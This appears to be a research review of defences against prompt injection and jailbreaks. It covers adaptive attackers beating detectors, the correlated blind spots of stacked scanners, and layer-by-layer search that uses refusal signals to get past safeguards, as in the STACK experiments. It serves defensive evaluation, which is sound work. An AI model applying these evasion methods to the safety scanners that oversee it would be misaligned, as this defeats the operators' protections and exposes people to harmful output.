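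The reinforcement-learning attacker got past the detector in every case. It switched the protected model from one text-classification task to another, for example from judging sentiment to spotting spam, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence. A longer or more random secret string would have made little difference, because the attacker didn't have to guess it, only to write text that diverted the protected model while the detector still followed its instructions.

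However, this attacker was unusually well informed. It had the methods section of the Data Sentinel paper, and its reward included a measure of how readily the detector would repeat the secret. It did poorly at first, then found a few partly successful attempts and improved on them rapidly. Those attempts would have been much harder to identify if the reward had only recorded a pass or fail. The result therefore shows that the design is weak, but not that an outsider without this information would have found the weakness.

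### People who didn't know what they were facing

The human contest is a better test of hidden configuration because participants didn't know that the system might have defences, and the organisers replaced the models' names with pseudonyms. But participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it worked, which most real prompt-injection attackers can't do.

The team compared people with automated search on 29 scenarios that both had attempted. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. This is partly because hundreds of people might attempt a scenario, whereas the search ran once. If 300 people each had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of them would succeed more than 99% of the time. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did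 worse than it.

The 100% figure is the relevant one for an operator that wants to know whether its system has weaknesses, or that expects successful attacks to spread. The individual results are more informative for an operator worried about a lone attacker, although three people are too few to say much.

The contest also recorded the success rate per attempt with and without each defence. MELON appeared to lower this rate sharply on some models. With the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, which would raise the average number of attempts needed from about 9 to 250. Operators should be cautious about this figure, because in the same contest the success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when the organisers added PromptGuard. A scanner that blocks suspicious text is very unlikely to make a model easier to attack. More likely, different people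 attempted the two versions, or they had learned something in between, and either could have distorted the MELON comparison too.

### Budgets, penalties and cost

Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how hard it was to defeat. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, they assumed an attacker who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Their search could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and their reinforcement-learning attacks used a proprietary model without safety training, which few outsiders could obtain.

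The query limit probably matters less than it appears to, because most successes came early and the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding Model Armor raised the median number of queries needed for success from 13 to 22. Nine extra queries are little extra work for an attacker, but they could matter a great deal if the operator closes accounts after a few flagged requests. The tests included no such penalty.

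The team also did not report how much money or skilled labour an attack took. Success rates alone don't show how well a defence deters attackers. A defence that 90% of attacks eventually defeat could still deter most people if each attack took a specialist a month, but would deter almost nobody if it took an afternoon.

They also mostly tested defences one at a time. They say their attacks still worked against combined guardrails, but they give detailed success rates only for one external defence at a time. They still see some value in scanners, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

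### Tests from 2026

Later work has confirmed that adaptation helps attackers, though the size of the effect varies a lot. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested several defences on two small open models, using attacks that observed only the outcome of each attempt. On the first model, the strongest attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average when static and 41.8% when adaptive. On the second, the gap was 11.5 points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign again did well on static tests, but adaptive attacks succeeded against defences in this group up to 50% of the time. These findings support the direction of the 2025 result but not its size. The lower figures don't show that the earlier ones were wrong, because the attackers and models were different.

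One comparison in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested how much it helps to hide a model's reasoning from attackers. Sixteen cooperating AI agents attacked models in 100 scenarios, with all defences outside the model switched off. An attack counted as successful if the model took an irrelevant action, even if it was harmless. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as both attacker and target, hiding the target's reasoning reduced successes within 150 queries from 39 to 27. With Gemini 4 Argon as the target, it reduced them from 8 to 0.

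Hiding feedback helps, but a better attacking model more than cancelled out the benefit. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, successes against Gemini 3.8 Flash rose from 27 to 66 even though the reasoning was still hidden. Successes against Argon itself rose from 0 to 13, and to 34 with the full allowance of 320 queries. This suggests that an operator can't count on a given amount of secrecy to provide a fixed level of protection.

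The same researchers ran a smaller test with the external defences switched on. They attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's commercial service, using the 80 AgentDojo scenarios from the 2025 study. An existing public attack tool succeeded in 2 scenarios, and their own attacker succeeded in 6 within 25 queries. The 2025 search had succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with Model Armor in about 45% of scenarios within 22 queries, half of its eventual 90%. The newer system was much harder to attack in so few tries. But the attacking model was not the strongest available, and the test can't separate the effect of the hidden defences from that of a better-trained model.

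*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents against deceptive pop-ups from two kinds of attacker. One knew nothing about the defence and used a fixed page, while the other knew how the defence worked and could revise the page over up to ten rounds. Neither had the defence's weights. Against SnapGuard, which looks for suspicious screenshots, the attack success rate on one type of agent was 16% for the first attacker and 81% for the second. This gap is much larger than MELON's, but the second attacker both knew the design and learned from feedback, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of secrecy alone.

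SnapGuard was also an exception. Of the 11 defences on that type of agent, nine let the uninformed attacker succeed at least 87% of the time, compared with 89% with no defence. Hiding such a defence doesn't help, because an attacker doesn't need to know about a scanner that doesn't detect the attack. When Zhang and colleagues retrained one of these detectors on their attack pages, it stopped all of those attacks, but on the same type of agent its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 77%.

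*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) found one kind of defence that withstood an adaptive attacker. The attacker tried to make models reveal secrets that the testers had placed in them. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before delivery, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The filter suited this task because an operator knows exactly which secrets to protect, whereas no operator can list every dangerous answer about biology.

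Other defences limit what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise attacks. Some make the agent settle on its plan before it reads any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues didn't test these because their attacks would have been bound to fail in most of the scenarios, though they add that such defences suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a protocol for testing defences that enforce fixed rules on an agent's actions, against an attacker who knows the rules. It reports that the outcome of a strong, optimised attack on these defences is still unknown.

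## How much protection does each added scanner give?

Operators usually run several scanners on the theory that one will catch what another misses. If a scanner misses 10% of attacks and the operator adds another that also misses 10%, together they could miss anywhere from 0% to 10%, depending on how many of the same attacks they miss and how the system combines their verdicts.

### Three ways to combine scanners

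If an operator blocks an exchange whenever any scanner flags it, an attack has to pass every scanner. Defenders assume this rule when they say that an attacker must bypass everything at once. The claim is weaker under other common rules for combining scanner results.

One way to combine scanners is to average their scores. Suppose two scanners score exchanges from 0 to 1, and the system blocks any exchange that averages 0.5 or more. An exchange that scores 0.8 on one scanner and 0.05 on the other averages 0.425 and gets through, even though one scanner rated it as probably harmful. An attacker can therefore offset a high score on one scanner with a very low score on the other.

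Averaging the scanners' scores partly cancels out their random errors, so the operator can often lower the threshold without blocking more harmless traffic. At a threshold of 0.45, the system would block an exchange that scored 0.48 on both scanners, although neither scanner would have blocked it at 0.5.

In a cascade, a cheap scanner checks everything and sends only the suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. Suppose the cheap scanner escalates 98% of attacks and the expensive one misses 10% of those. The system then misses the 2% that were never escalated plus another 9.8%, or 11.8% in total. The expensive scanner would miss only 10% if it checked everything, so this cascade saves money but gives slightly less protection.

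A cascade can make fewer errors than its second stage alone if the first stage's score also counts towards the verdict. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes a cascade with two thresholds for a probe's score. The system treats prompts above the upper threshold as attacks, lets those below the lower threshold through, and sends the rest to a language model. When Google DeepMind's researchers sent about 8% of prompts to the language model, the cascade had a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. But the language model never checks prompts that score below the lower threshold, and the researchers say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

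### How misses add up

Suppose each scanner misses 10% of attacks, and the operator blocks an exchange if any scanner flags it. If the misses are independent, two scanners will both miss 1% of attacks (10% of 10%), and three will all miss 0.1%.

Suppose three scanners each miss 10% of attacks. If 5% of attacks evade all three, perhaps because they look like legitimate research, and the scanners' other misses are independent, then together they miss about 5.0% of attacks. That is 50 times the 0.1% they would miss if all their misses were independent.

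The table shows what happens as the operator adds scanners. The last column assumes that each scanner wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless traffic.

| Scanners | Attacks missed if misses are independent | Attacks missed if 5% evade every scanner | Harmless traffic flagged, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.26% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 5.00% | 0.4% |

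If the scanners share a blind spot, a second scanner is worth having, but a third catches only another 0.25% of attacks and a fourth catches almost none. Each added scanner still produces more false positives. If the scanners' mistakes on harmless traffic are independent, three scanners flag almost 0.3% of it. On a service that handles 10 million exchanges a day, three scanners would block about 30,000 harmless ones, compared with 10,000 for a single scanner.

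An operator should therefore compare adding a new scanner with lowering the existing scanner's threshold. If the operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of 0.2%, it could run two scanners at 0.1% each or one at 0.2%. Adding the second scanner is better only if it catches more additional attacks than lowering the threshold would.

For two scanners that check the same inputs, the following formula gives the share of attacks that both miss:

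joint miss = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each scanner misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both scanners miss exactly the same attacks. If each scanner misses 10% of attacks, the joint miss rate is 1% + ρ × 9%, or 5.5% when ρ is 0.5. The second scanner then stops 45% of the attacks that the first one missed, compared with 90% if the misses were independent.

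When one scanner is much better than the other, even a modest correlation between their misses can mean that the weaker scanner catches nothing that the stronger one misses. For example, if one misses 10% of attacks and the other 1%, they can jointly miss at most 1%, and at that limit the correlation is only about 0.30.

### What an attacker does with a shared blind spot

Each of these percentages is an average over a set of attacks, but a real attacker looks for one that works and then sends more like it.

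If three scanners jointly miss one attack in 1,000, someone trying attacks at random needs about 1,000 attempts on average to get one through. If they jointly miss 5%, the average falls to about 20. Whether the attacker can repeat that first success may matter even more. An attack that got through because of three unrelated mistakes may stop working when the attacker changes the question, but one that got through a shared blind spot may reveal a whole kind of request that every scanner misjudges. If the attacker then sends only requests of that kind, the system misses nearly all of them instead of 5%. A smaller blind spot would take longer to find but would be just as useful once found.

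*Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) combined three detectors that other teams had designed to spot images altered to fool an image classifier. The system rejected an image if any detector flagged it. The attacker knew everything about the system, including the detectors' learned weights.

Warren He and colleagues measured how much an attacker had to alter each image to fool a classifier, as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The average was 0.11 with no detectors and 0.18 when the attacker also had to fool three detectors at once. That is about 60% more, but people still couldn't see the change.

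To find out why the combination helped so little, they took images made to fool one detector and tried them on the other two. The table names each detector after the first author of the paper that proposed it.

| Images made to fool | Also fooled Gong's detector | Also fooled Metzen's detector | Also fooled Feinman's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong's detector | – | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen's detector | 51% | – | 92% |
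| Feinman's detector | 21% | 18% | – |

Feinman's detector caught very few of the images made to fool either of the others, so it would add little to them. Gong's and Metzen's detectors each caught about four-fifths of the images made to fool Feinman's, but combining all three still didn't stop the attacker, who could design images to fool them all from the start. A low transfer rate between two scanners shows that an attack on one usually fails on the other, but an attack that fools both may still be easy to find.

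The same team tested two defences whose designers had chosen the parts to complement each other. On handwritten digits, the attacker succeeded on every image, but had to change the images 23% more to fool one defence than to fool its stronger part alone. The other defence required 81% more change than an unprotected classifier.

In *ATHENA*, Meng, Su and colleagues (2020) were more optimistic about combining weak defences. They trained up to 72 classifiers, each on images transformed in a different way, such as by rotation or compression, and combined the outputs by majority vote or averaging. Error rates under attack generally fell as they added classifiers, and a varied set usually did better than one built from a single type of transformation.

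However, most of these attacks were not aimed at the combined system. When the attacker knew about it, the error rate was only 10% to 20% lower than for an undefended classifier, and on the weakest set of attacks it was no lower. That test also used a simple one-step attack, which He and colleagues had warned can fail where repeated optimisation succeeds. The two papers don't really conflict, because variety seems to help a good deal against attacks designed for something else, but much less against an attacker who knows the whole combination. Variety also made attacks about five times slower to produce, which could matter to an attacker with limited resources.

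### Measuring a stack of seven safeguards

Experts often recommend stacking safeguards around language models because different safeguards should fail on different attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) argue in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that nobody had measured whether they do, partly because researchers had confused three questions.

A tester can attack each safeguard separately, with a new prompt for each, and check whether the same harmful requests get past both. They can also give both safeguards the same prompt and check whether both miss it, which is the situation the formula above describes. Or they can attack the whole stack and measure how often they succeed. These tests can give different results. For instance, two scanners might both fail on a question about explosives when attacked separately, even though each would have caught the prompt that fooled the other.

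Alotaibi and Ahmed measured all three on Vicuna-7B, a small open model with weak safety training, using 100 harmful requests. The stack had seven safeguards:

- a filter that flags text the model rates as improbable
- a simpler statistical check for unusual text
- a guard model, which is a separate language model with 8 billion parameters trained to recognise harmful content
- two linear probes, one reading an early layer of the protected model and one a middle layer
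- a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a wrapper that makes several slightly garbled copies of the request and returns a response from the majority, whether that is to answer or to refuse

An attack succeeded only if it got past every safeguard. The attacker was an automated search that had information about which safeguards were in place, and Alotaibi and Ahmed ran it three times on each request.

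Five of the seven safeguards had almost no effect on the search. It succeeded in 74% of attempts with no safeguard, 3% with the guard model, 65% with the wrapper, and between 72% and 75% with each of the other five. Those five can still help against other attacks. The filter for improbable text, for example, blocked every prompt from an older kind of attack but none from the search.

#### Did the safeguards share blind spots?

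When the researchers attacked the safeguards separately, the correlation between any two of them (leaving out the guard model) was between 0.49 and 0.65. This is not strong evidence of shared blind spots, because two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguards had a correlation of 0.62 on average, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that level.

The main reason is that some harmful requests were much easier to get answered than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how readily the unprotected model answered each request, the average correlation fell by 71%. They say the experiment can't show whether the particular safeguards caused the shared failures, because most of the pattern was already present in the unprotected model. They don't conclude that the safeguards fail independently.

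In the test with identical prompts, the filter for improbable text and the early-layer probe had a correlation of exactly 1 on 800 attack prompts because neither blocked any of them, so the system gave the unprotected model's answer every time. This correlation could also be misread, as evidence that the two scanners had the same blind spot. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the unprotected model in any such comparison.

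#### How did the whole stack do?

An operator that has tested its safeguards only one at a time might assume that a request will get through the combined safeguards only if it got through each one separately. The table compares that prediction with the results when the researchers attacked the combined safeguards directly. The figures are shares of 300 attempts.

| Combination | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Strongest safeguard alone |
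|---|---|---|---|
| Both probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
| Statistical check and wrapper | 59% | 66% | 65% |
| Six safeguards, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| All seven | 2% | 2% | 3% |

The prediction was too optimistic in every case except the full stack, where attacks rarely succeeded. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone. The six-member stack did better, but by less than half as much as predicted.

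Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards. Chance probably explains a good part of it too, because the search doesn't succeed on the same requests every time. Two runs on the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, so by the formula both succeed on about 67%. That matches the prediction for the two probes, which blocked nothing. Requiring success in two separate runs made the probes look protective, and requiring it in six would make the effect larger. Whatever the cause, an operator that relied on the prediction would overestimate its security.

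The full stack also refused far more harmless requests than the guard model alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested this on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, so the refusal rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary traffic. The system refused 26% of these prompts with the guard model alone and 83% with all seven safeguards. Attack success fell from 3.0% to 2.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

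Testing the safeguards separately also underestimated how many harmless prompts the stack would refuse. Those tests predicted 60%, but the stack also refused 23 prompts that the system had not refused with any single safeguard. Two of the safeguards change how the model responds instead of just blocking, and combining them caused extra refusals.

The 60% figure would have been 81% if the safeguards had made independent mistakes on harmless prompts. The overlap is good for users because fewer harmless prompts are wrongly flagged. Ideally, an operator wants scanners that miss different attacks but wrongly flag the same harmless requests, and there is no obvious reason to expect both from one design. A scanner that detects something the others don't is more likely to catch new attacks, but also more likely to block people the others would have let through.

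#### A different attacker

The guard model looked like the only safeguard worth keeping until the researchers tried a second kind of attack, in which another language model rewrote the requests. It made about one-thirtieth as many attempts per request as the first search, and it did much worse against every other safeguard. Against the guard model it succeeded 19% of the time, up from 3%. It succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard at all, so the guard model gave little protection against it. (The comparison is probably a little unfair to the guard model, because attacks on protected systems began with prompts that had already been refined on the unprotected one.)

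Both the miss rates and the correlation in the formula therefore depend on the attacker, so an operator can't measure them once and treat them as fixed. Engineers who design backup systems for machinery also worry about parts failing together, but they usually assume that the distribution of stresses on the machine doesn't change, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an attacker chooses the distribution of inputs the scanners face.

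Their results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems, because the tests used two open models of about 7 billion parameters and single-message attacks. On the second model, Llama 2, which had stronger safety training, the full stack stopped all 300 attacks but also refused every harmless prompt. Without the guard model, 6.3% of attacks succeeded, compared with a predicted 1.3%. The method also works poorly on good scanners, the ones operators of advanced models would most like to know about, because a scanner that rarely misses gives the tester too few misses to compare.

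### A probe and an external scanner

Anthropic has published more encouraging evidence about stronger scanners. Cunningham and colleagues compared three scanners on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human attempts to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One was a probe that read Claude Sonnet 4's activations across all its layers. The other two were external scanners that read the text. Anthropic built the larger of these from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller was about a third of its size.

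The researchers combined the scanners in pairs by taking a weighted average of their raw scores. They set every scanner and every pair to refuse 0.1% of exchanges in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. This makes the comparison fairer than if a pair blocked whenever either scanner flagged an exchange, because no pair could look better just by refusing more.

The probe and the larger external scanner had the lowest attack success rate of any pairing, much lower than either had alone. Combining the two external scanners helped only modestly. Scores from the probe and the larger scanner were also less correlated than scores from the two external scanners, which suggests that the first pair's mistakes were more independent. All three were trained on the same kind of data, so the difference probably came from what each takes as input.

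*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found something similar in a different task, recognising conversations in which a great deal is at stake. Adding a language-model monitor to a probe improved the results even when the monitor was worse than the probe on its own.

Anthropic's result has some limits. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights using the same exchanges they tested it on, which makes the pairs look somewhat better than they would on new data. This probably matters little for the best pair, since equal weights did almost as well. The correlation measure compared how the scanners ranked all the exchanges, not only the ones they missed. Most importantly, the test was static, and the people who wrote the attacks were not trying to fool the probe and the scanner together. He and colleagues found that detectors with fairly low transfer rates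 can still fail when an attacker targets all of them.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, an attacker can shape what a model writes more easily than its internal activations, which is a reason to expect probes to hold up better. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show that not every probe does. Their middle-layer probe blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in plain form, but none of the 300 prompts that the search produced against it on Vicuna. It was simpler than Anthropic's, reading only one layer of a much smaller model, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their own probe worked less well with fewer layers. A better probe may therefore resist adaptation better, but reading activations doesn't guarantee that it will.

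#### The production system

Anthropic's production system uses a probe and an external scanner in a cascade. The probe escalates 5.5% of exchanges to the scanner, and the system refuses fewer than one in 100 of those.

An attacker can get through by beating only the probe, because an exchange goes to the external scanner only if the probe's score reaches the escalation threshold. But the threshold is low, and the probe keeps scoring the reply as it gets longer, so the attacker has to keep the score down until the reply ends.

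An escalated exchange can also get through if one scanner rates it as very safe. Suppose positive raw scores indicate harm, negative ones indicate safety, and the system blocks anything above zero. With the system's weights of 0.55 and 0.45, a score of 2 from the probe and −3 from the external scanner gives 1.1 minus 1.35, or −0.25, and the exchange goes through. The probe would have blocked it if either scanner could block on its own. The operator gives up that protection in exchange for fewer refusals and much lower costs. Human testers still found this system harder to break than Anthropic's earlier ones, so averaging the scores evidently didn't make it easy to beat.

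The text each scanner reads may matter more than the number of scanners. Anthropic's earlier system used one scanner for the user's request and another for the model's reply, so neither could check the reply against the request. When Anthropic replaced them with a single scanner that read both together, human testers found fewer than half as many serious attacks per query. The new scanner cost about 50% more to run, partly because it used a larger model to check replies, and the larger model may explain some of the improvement.

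Even scanners that read different things can miss the same attacks if their developers trained them on the same definition of harm. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* that harmless-looking answers from a well-protected model can still help someone build a harmful capability elsewhere. Adding more scanners will not prevent this if all of them classify those answers as harmless.

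## Must an attacker beat every safeguard at once?

A successful input has to get past every safeguard in the system, but the attacker doesn't have to find it all at once. If they can work out how to pass each safeguard in turn and then combine what they have learned, an extra layer adds far less work than the defender might expect.

*Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) takes the common view that layering favours the defender, because an attacker has to cross every layer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), among others, supports this view by multiplying the miss rates of layers assumed to be independent. For one type of attack on four layers of a government chatbot, *CivicShield* (2026) puts the product at 0.045% in the idealised case. This is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, so an attacker who can keep trying would need about 2,200 attempts on average,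 and fewer if they learn from their failures.

### How feedback changes the cost

Suppose a system has *k* layers, and a fraction *q* of the inputs an attacker might try gets past each layer, independently of the others. An input chosen at random passes all the layers with probability qᵏ, so the attacker needs about 1/qᵏ trials on average. If they can solve the layers one at a time, they need about 1/q trials for each layer, or about k/q in total.

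With three layers that each let through one input in 1,000, blind search takes about a billion trials and layer-by-layer search takes about 3,000. A fourth layer raises blind search to a trillion trials and layer-by-layer search to 4,000.

An attacker doesn't need direct access to each layer to search for a bypass one layer at a time, which takes fewer attempts than trying to beat every layer at once. Knowing which layer stopped each attempt can be enough. The attacker can then vary the input until it passes the first layer, keep the part that worked, and vary the rest until the input passes the second layer too.

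The economist Herbert Simon made the same point in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), using the example of a safe whose lock has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief turning the dials blindly would need about 50 billion billion tries on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right setting, the thief can set them one by one and needs only about 500.

Home internet routers once had a lock of this kind. The CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) describes an eight-digit PIN that let devices join a wireless network. After a wrong guess, the router's reply showed whether the first four digits were right. The last digit was a checksum that anyone could calculate from the other seven. An attacker needed at most 10,000 guesses for the first half and 1,000 for the second, a total of 11,000 instead of 100 million. The checksum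 cut the maximum number of guesses by a factor of ten, and the feedback cut it by a further factor of about 900.

Many of these routers also allowed unlimited guesses. One manufacturer, Technicolor, locked its routers for five minutes after five wrong guesses, and found that trying every PIN would still take only about eight days. If the routers had given no feedback on the first half of the PIN, trying every PIN would have required ten million guesses and taken about 19 years with the same lockout. Limiting attempts slows an attacker much more when each attempt reveals little.

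Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, turn this idea into a general bound. They measure how much each response tells an attacker about whatever the attacker is trying to find out. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. To reduce the chance of failure to ε, an attacker needs at least this many queries:

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

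If one response can leak at most *I* = 0.01 bits of information, an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of failure needs at least 664 queries. Halving that limit doubles the number of queries.

The three-layer example roughly fits this pattern. If one trial in a billion succeeds, a reply that shows only success or failure carries about 0.00000003 bits. A reply that also identifies which layer blocked the attempt carries about 0.011 bits, about 360,000 times as much. Searching for a way past all three layers at once took about 330,000 times as many trials as searching layer by layer.

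Kaneko and Baldwin tested their bound on seven language models. Attackers who saw only a model's answers needed about 1,000 queries. Those who also saw the probabilities behind each word needed about 100, and those who saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen. For attackers who adapted, the number of queries fell almost exactly in proportion to the information leaked. Attackers who didn't adapt needed far more queries and couldn't make full use of the extra information. The tests targeted the models themselves, not a set of scanners, so they support the general relationship but don't measure how much an attacker gains by knowing which safeguard acted.

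### When the layers aren't independent or the solutions clash

The gap between a billion and 3,000 depends on assuming that the layers miss inputs independently and that a bypass for one layer doesn't stop the bypass for another from working.

If the layers share blind spots, blind search needs far fewer trials. Suppose one input in 1,000 passes the first layer, and any input that passes it has a 10% chance of passing each of the other two. Blind search then takes about 100,000 trials instead of a billion, while layer-by-layer search takes about 1,020. If every input that passes one layer passes them all, both kinds of search take about 1,000 trials, and hiding which layer acted doesn't help the operator. Hiding this information can therefore add to the protection that diverse scanners provide, but can't replace them.

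Layer-by-layer search takes more trials when solutions to different safeguards clash. For instance, a change that gets a request past a scanner may distract the model from the question. If only one set of solutions in ten still works when combined, the attacker needs about ten sets, or 30,000 trials. That is ten times as many as before, but still far fewer than a billion. In this example, layer-by-layer search loses its advantage only if fewer than about three sets in a million work (in general, a fraction kqᵏ⁻¹). An operator that relies on clashes for protection therefore needs almost every set to fail.

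### What an attacker can tell about each layer

McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), at FAR.AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this with real scanners. Their paper, *STACK*, sorts attackers by whether they can examine the safeguards separately.

| Access | What the attacker can do | How it can arise |
|---|---|---|
| Separable | Run each safeguard alone and see its verdict | The operator also offers a scanner as a stand-alone service, or the attacker has a similar system |
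| Semi-separable | Send requests only to the whole system, but tell which safeguard blocked them | Different refusal messages or response times |
| Inseparable | See only how the whole system responds | The operator leaks nothing about the individual safeguards |

The second dimension of their grid is whether the attacker has black-box or white-box access to each safeguard.

Operators would like to offer only inseparable, black-box access, but McKenzie and colleagues warn that this is hard because even well-designed systems often leak information through side channels, such as response times. At the time of their tests, Claude Opus 4's API showed which component had blocked a request, and they could infer the same about GPT-5 from how it handled successive requests.

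### The STACK experiment

Because commercial systems are proprietary, McKenzie and colleagues built an open one to attack. They placed an input scanner and an output scanner around Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and blocked an exchange if either scanner flagged it. They first tested several openly available models as scanners against three existing attacks not designed for layered systems. The attack that worked best overall rephrased each question up to 40 times. The table shows its results as the share of questions for which at least one version got a fully harmful answer.

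| Scanner | ClearHarm questions | StrongREJECT questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 65% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 84% | 57% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 77% | 47% |
| WildGuard | 64% | 41% |
| ShieldGemma | 13% | 24% |
| Qwen3 with written instructions | 1% | 33% |
| Gemma 2 with written instructions | 0% | 12% |

The questions in ClearHarm are about weapons and have no plausible innocent purpose. StrongREJECT covers more topics, and many of its questions could be read as legitimate, which makes them easier to disguise.

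The best scanner was an ordinary version of Google's Gemma 2, given instructions and a few examples. It did better than ShieldGemma, which Google had trained from the same model specifically for this job. The other two existing attacks also failed completely against the Gemma 2 scanner on both sets of questions.

McKenzie and colleagues obtained these results with thresholds set so that each pair of scanners refused 15% of harmless requests, a false-positive rate they describe as impractical for most uses and very favourable to the defender. At that rate, a service with 10 million harmless exchanges a day would refuse 1.5 million of them. The rate would probably be somewhat lower on ordinary traffic, since the test set included harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake.

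The researchers then attacked the best system in stages. When they could tell which layer had blocked an attempt, they succeeded on 71% of the ClearHarm questions. Without that information, they transferred an attack from a different system and succeeded on 33%. The first attack took 507 hours on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, and cost about $1,000 at the prices of the time. The second took 15 hours and cost about $30. Neither figure includes the considerable cost of tuning the attacks beforehand.

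A set of scanners that looked perfect against existing attacks failed on most questions against an attack designed for it. Clashes between the attacker's solutions helped the defender a little. The staged attack worked less well on the unprotected model than simple rephrasing did, because the added material sometimes made the answers less useful or took them off topic. With the best of the four fully tested combinations, the scanners stopped little of what would have worked without them. Most of the gap between 71% and the 99% that rephrasing achieved on the unprotected model therefore seems to come from these clashes.

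The difference between 71% and 33% doesn't measure only the value of knowing which layer acted. McKenzie and colleagues call that information critical to the attack in their plain-language summary, *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (2025), but the two attacks differed in other ways too. The transferred one used about one thirty-fourth as much computing, and its developers could see the scores of the scanners they practised on. To save time, they also chose the most promising versions partly by testing them on individual components of the target, which an outsider who can only query the whole system couldn't do. They argue that an attacker could test whole combinations instead, but they didn't try this. A cleaner comparison would run the same attack twice with the same budget, hiding the layer information in one run.

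The two figures may not carry over directly to a leading commercial system, because the models were small and the scanners lacked the extensive specialised training that Anthropic gives its own. The output scanner also checked each answer only after the model had finished it, whereas many operators scan answers while showing them to users as the model writes. McKenzie and colleagues say their transferred attack wouldn't work against a scanner of that kind, although showing text early could leak the beginnings of harmful answers, which an attacker might piece together over several attempts.

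The system also had no scanner that read the question and answer together. The researchers left one out because an input that fooled the input scanner might also fool the combined one. That concern is reasonable, but Anthropic's system held up better in human testing after the company switched to a scanner that reads both.

### Evidence from commercial systems

McKenzie and colleagues also applied the general approach to two commercial models from 2025, using different techniques. They found a universal jailbreak of Claude Opus 4 that succeeded on 79 of 100 questions about biological weapons, and on all of them when another model could rephrase the questions. They got harmful answers about biological weapons from GPT-5 too. Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the answers were harmful and fixed some of the weaknesses. Both companies have since released newer models, so the results show that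 the approach can work on a commercial system, but not how well it would work today.

Knowing which layer blocked an attempt wasn't always enough to get past it. Automated search alone made no progress against Opus 4's input scanner, because the scanner blocked every attempt and the failures all looked the same. The search became useful only after people had found an approach that worked some of the time. In terms of the earlier calculation, *q* was so small that blind trial and error couldn't beat even one layer. The number of harmful requests would also have got the testers' account banned if Anthropic hadn't approved the work.

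One GPT-5 safeguard flagged the conversation only after the model had delivered its full response, so the attackers didn't need to beat it to get their first answer. After that, harmful requests from the same account became harder to make. A safeguard that acts this late can limit a long project, but it shouldn't count as a layer when an operator estimates the chance that an attacker gets a single dangerous answer.

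### Hiding which layer acted

McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike. When a scanner flags a request, for example, the operator could have the main model write the refusal, so that it resembles the model's own refusals. This requires little extra computing, but it deprives honest customers of useful information.

Anthropic, by contrast, currently tells developers when a scanner has blocked a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, when a scanner declines a request to models such as Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5, a label marks the response as a refusal and names the policy area. The developer's software can then send the request to another Claude model, which will usually answer it. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a similar signal for when a scanner interrupts an answer in progress. Without these labels, software couldn't easily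 distinguish a scanner's false alarm from any other refusal, and couldn't determine when to retry.

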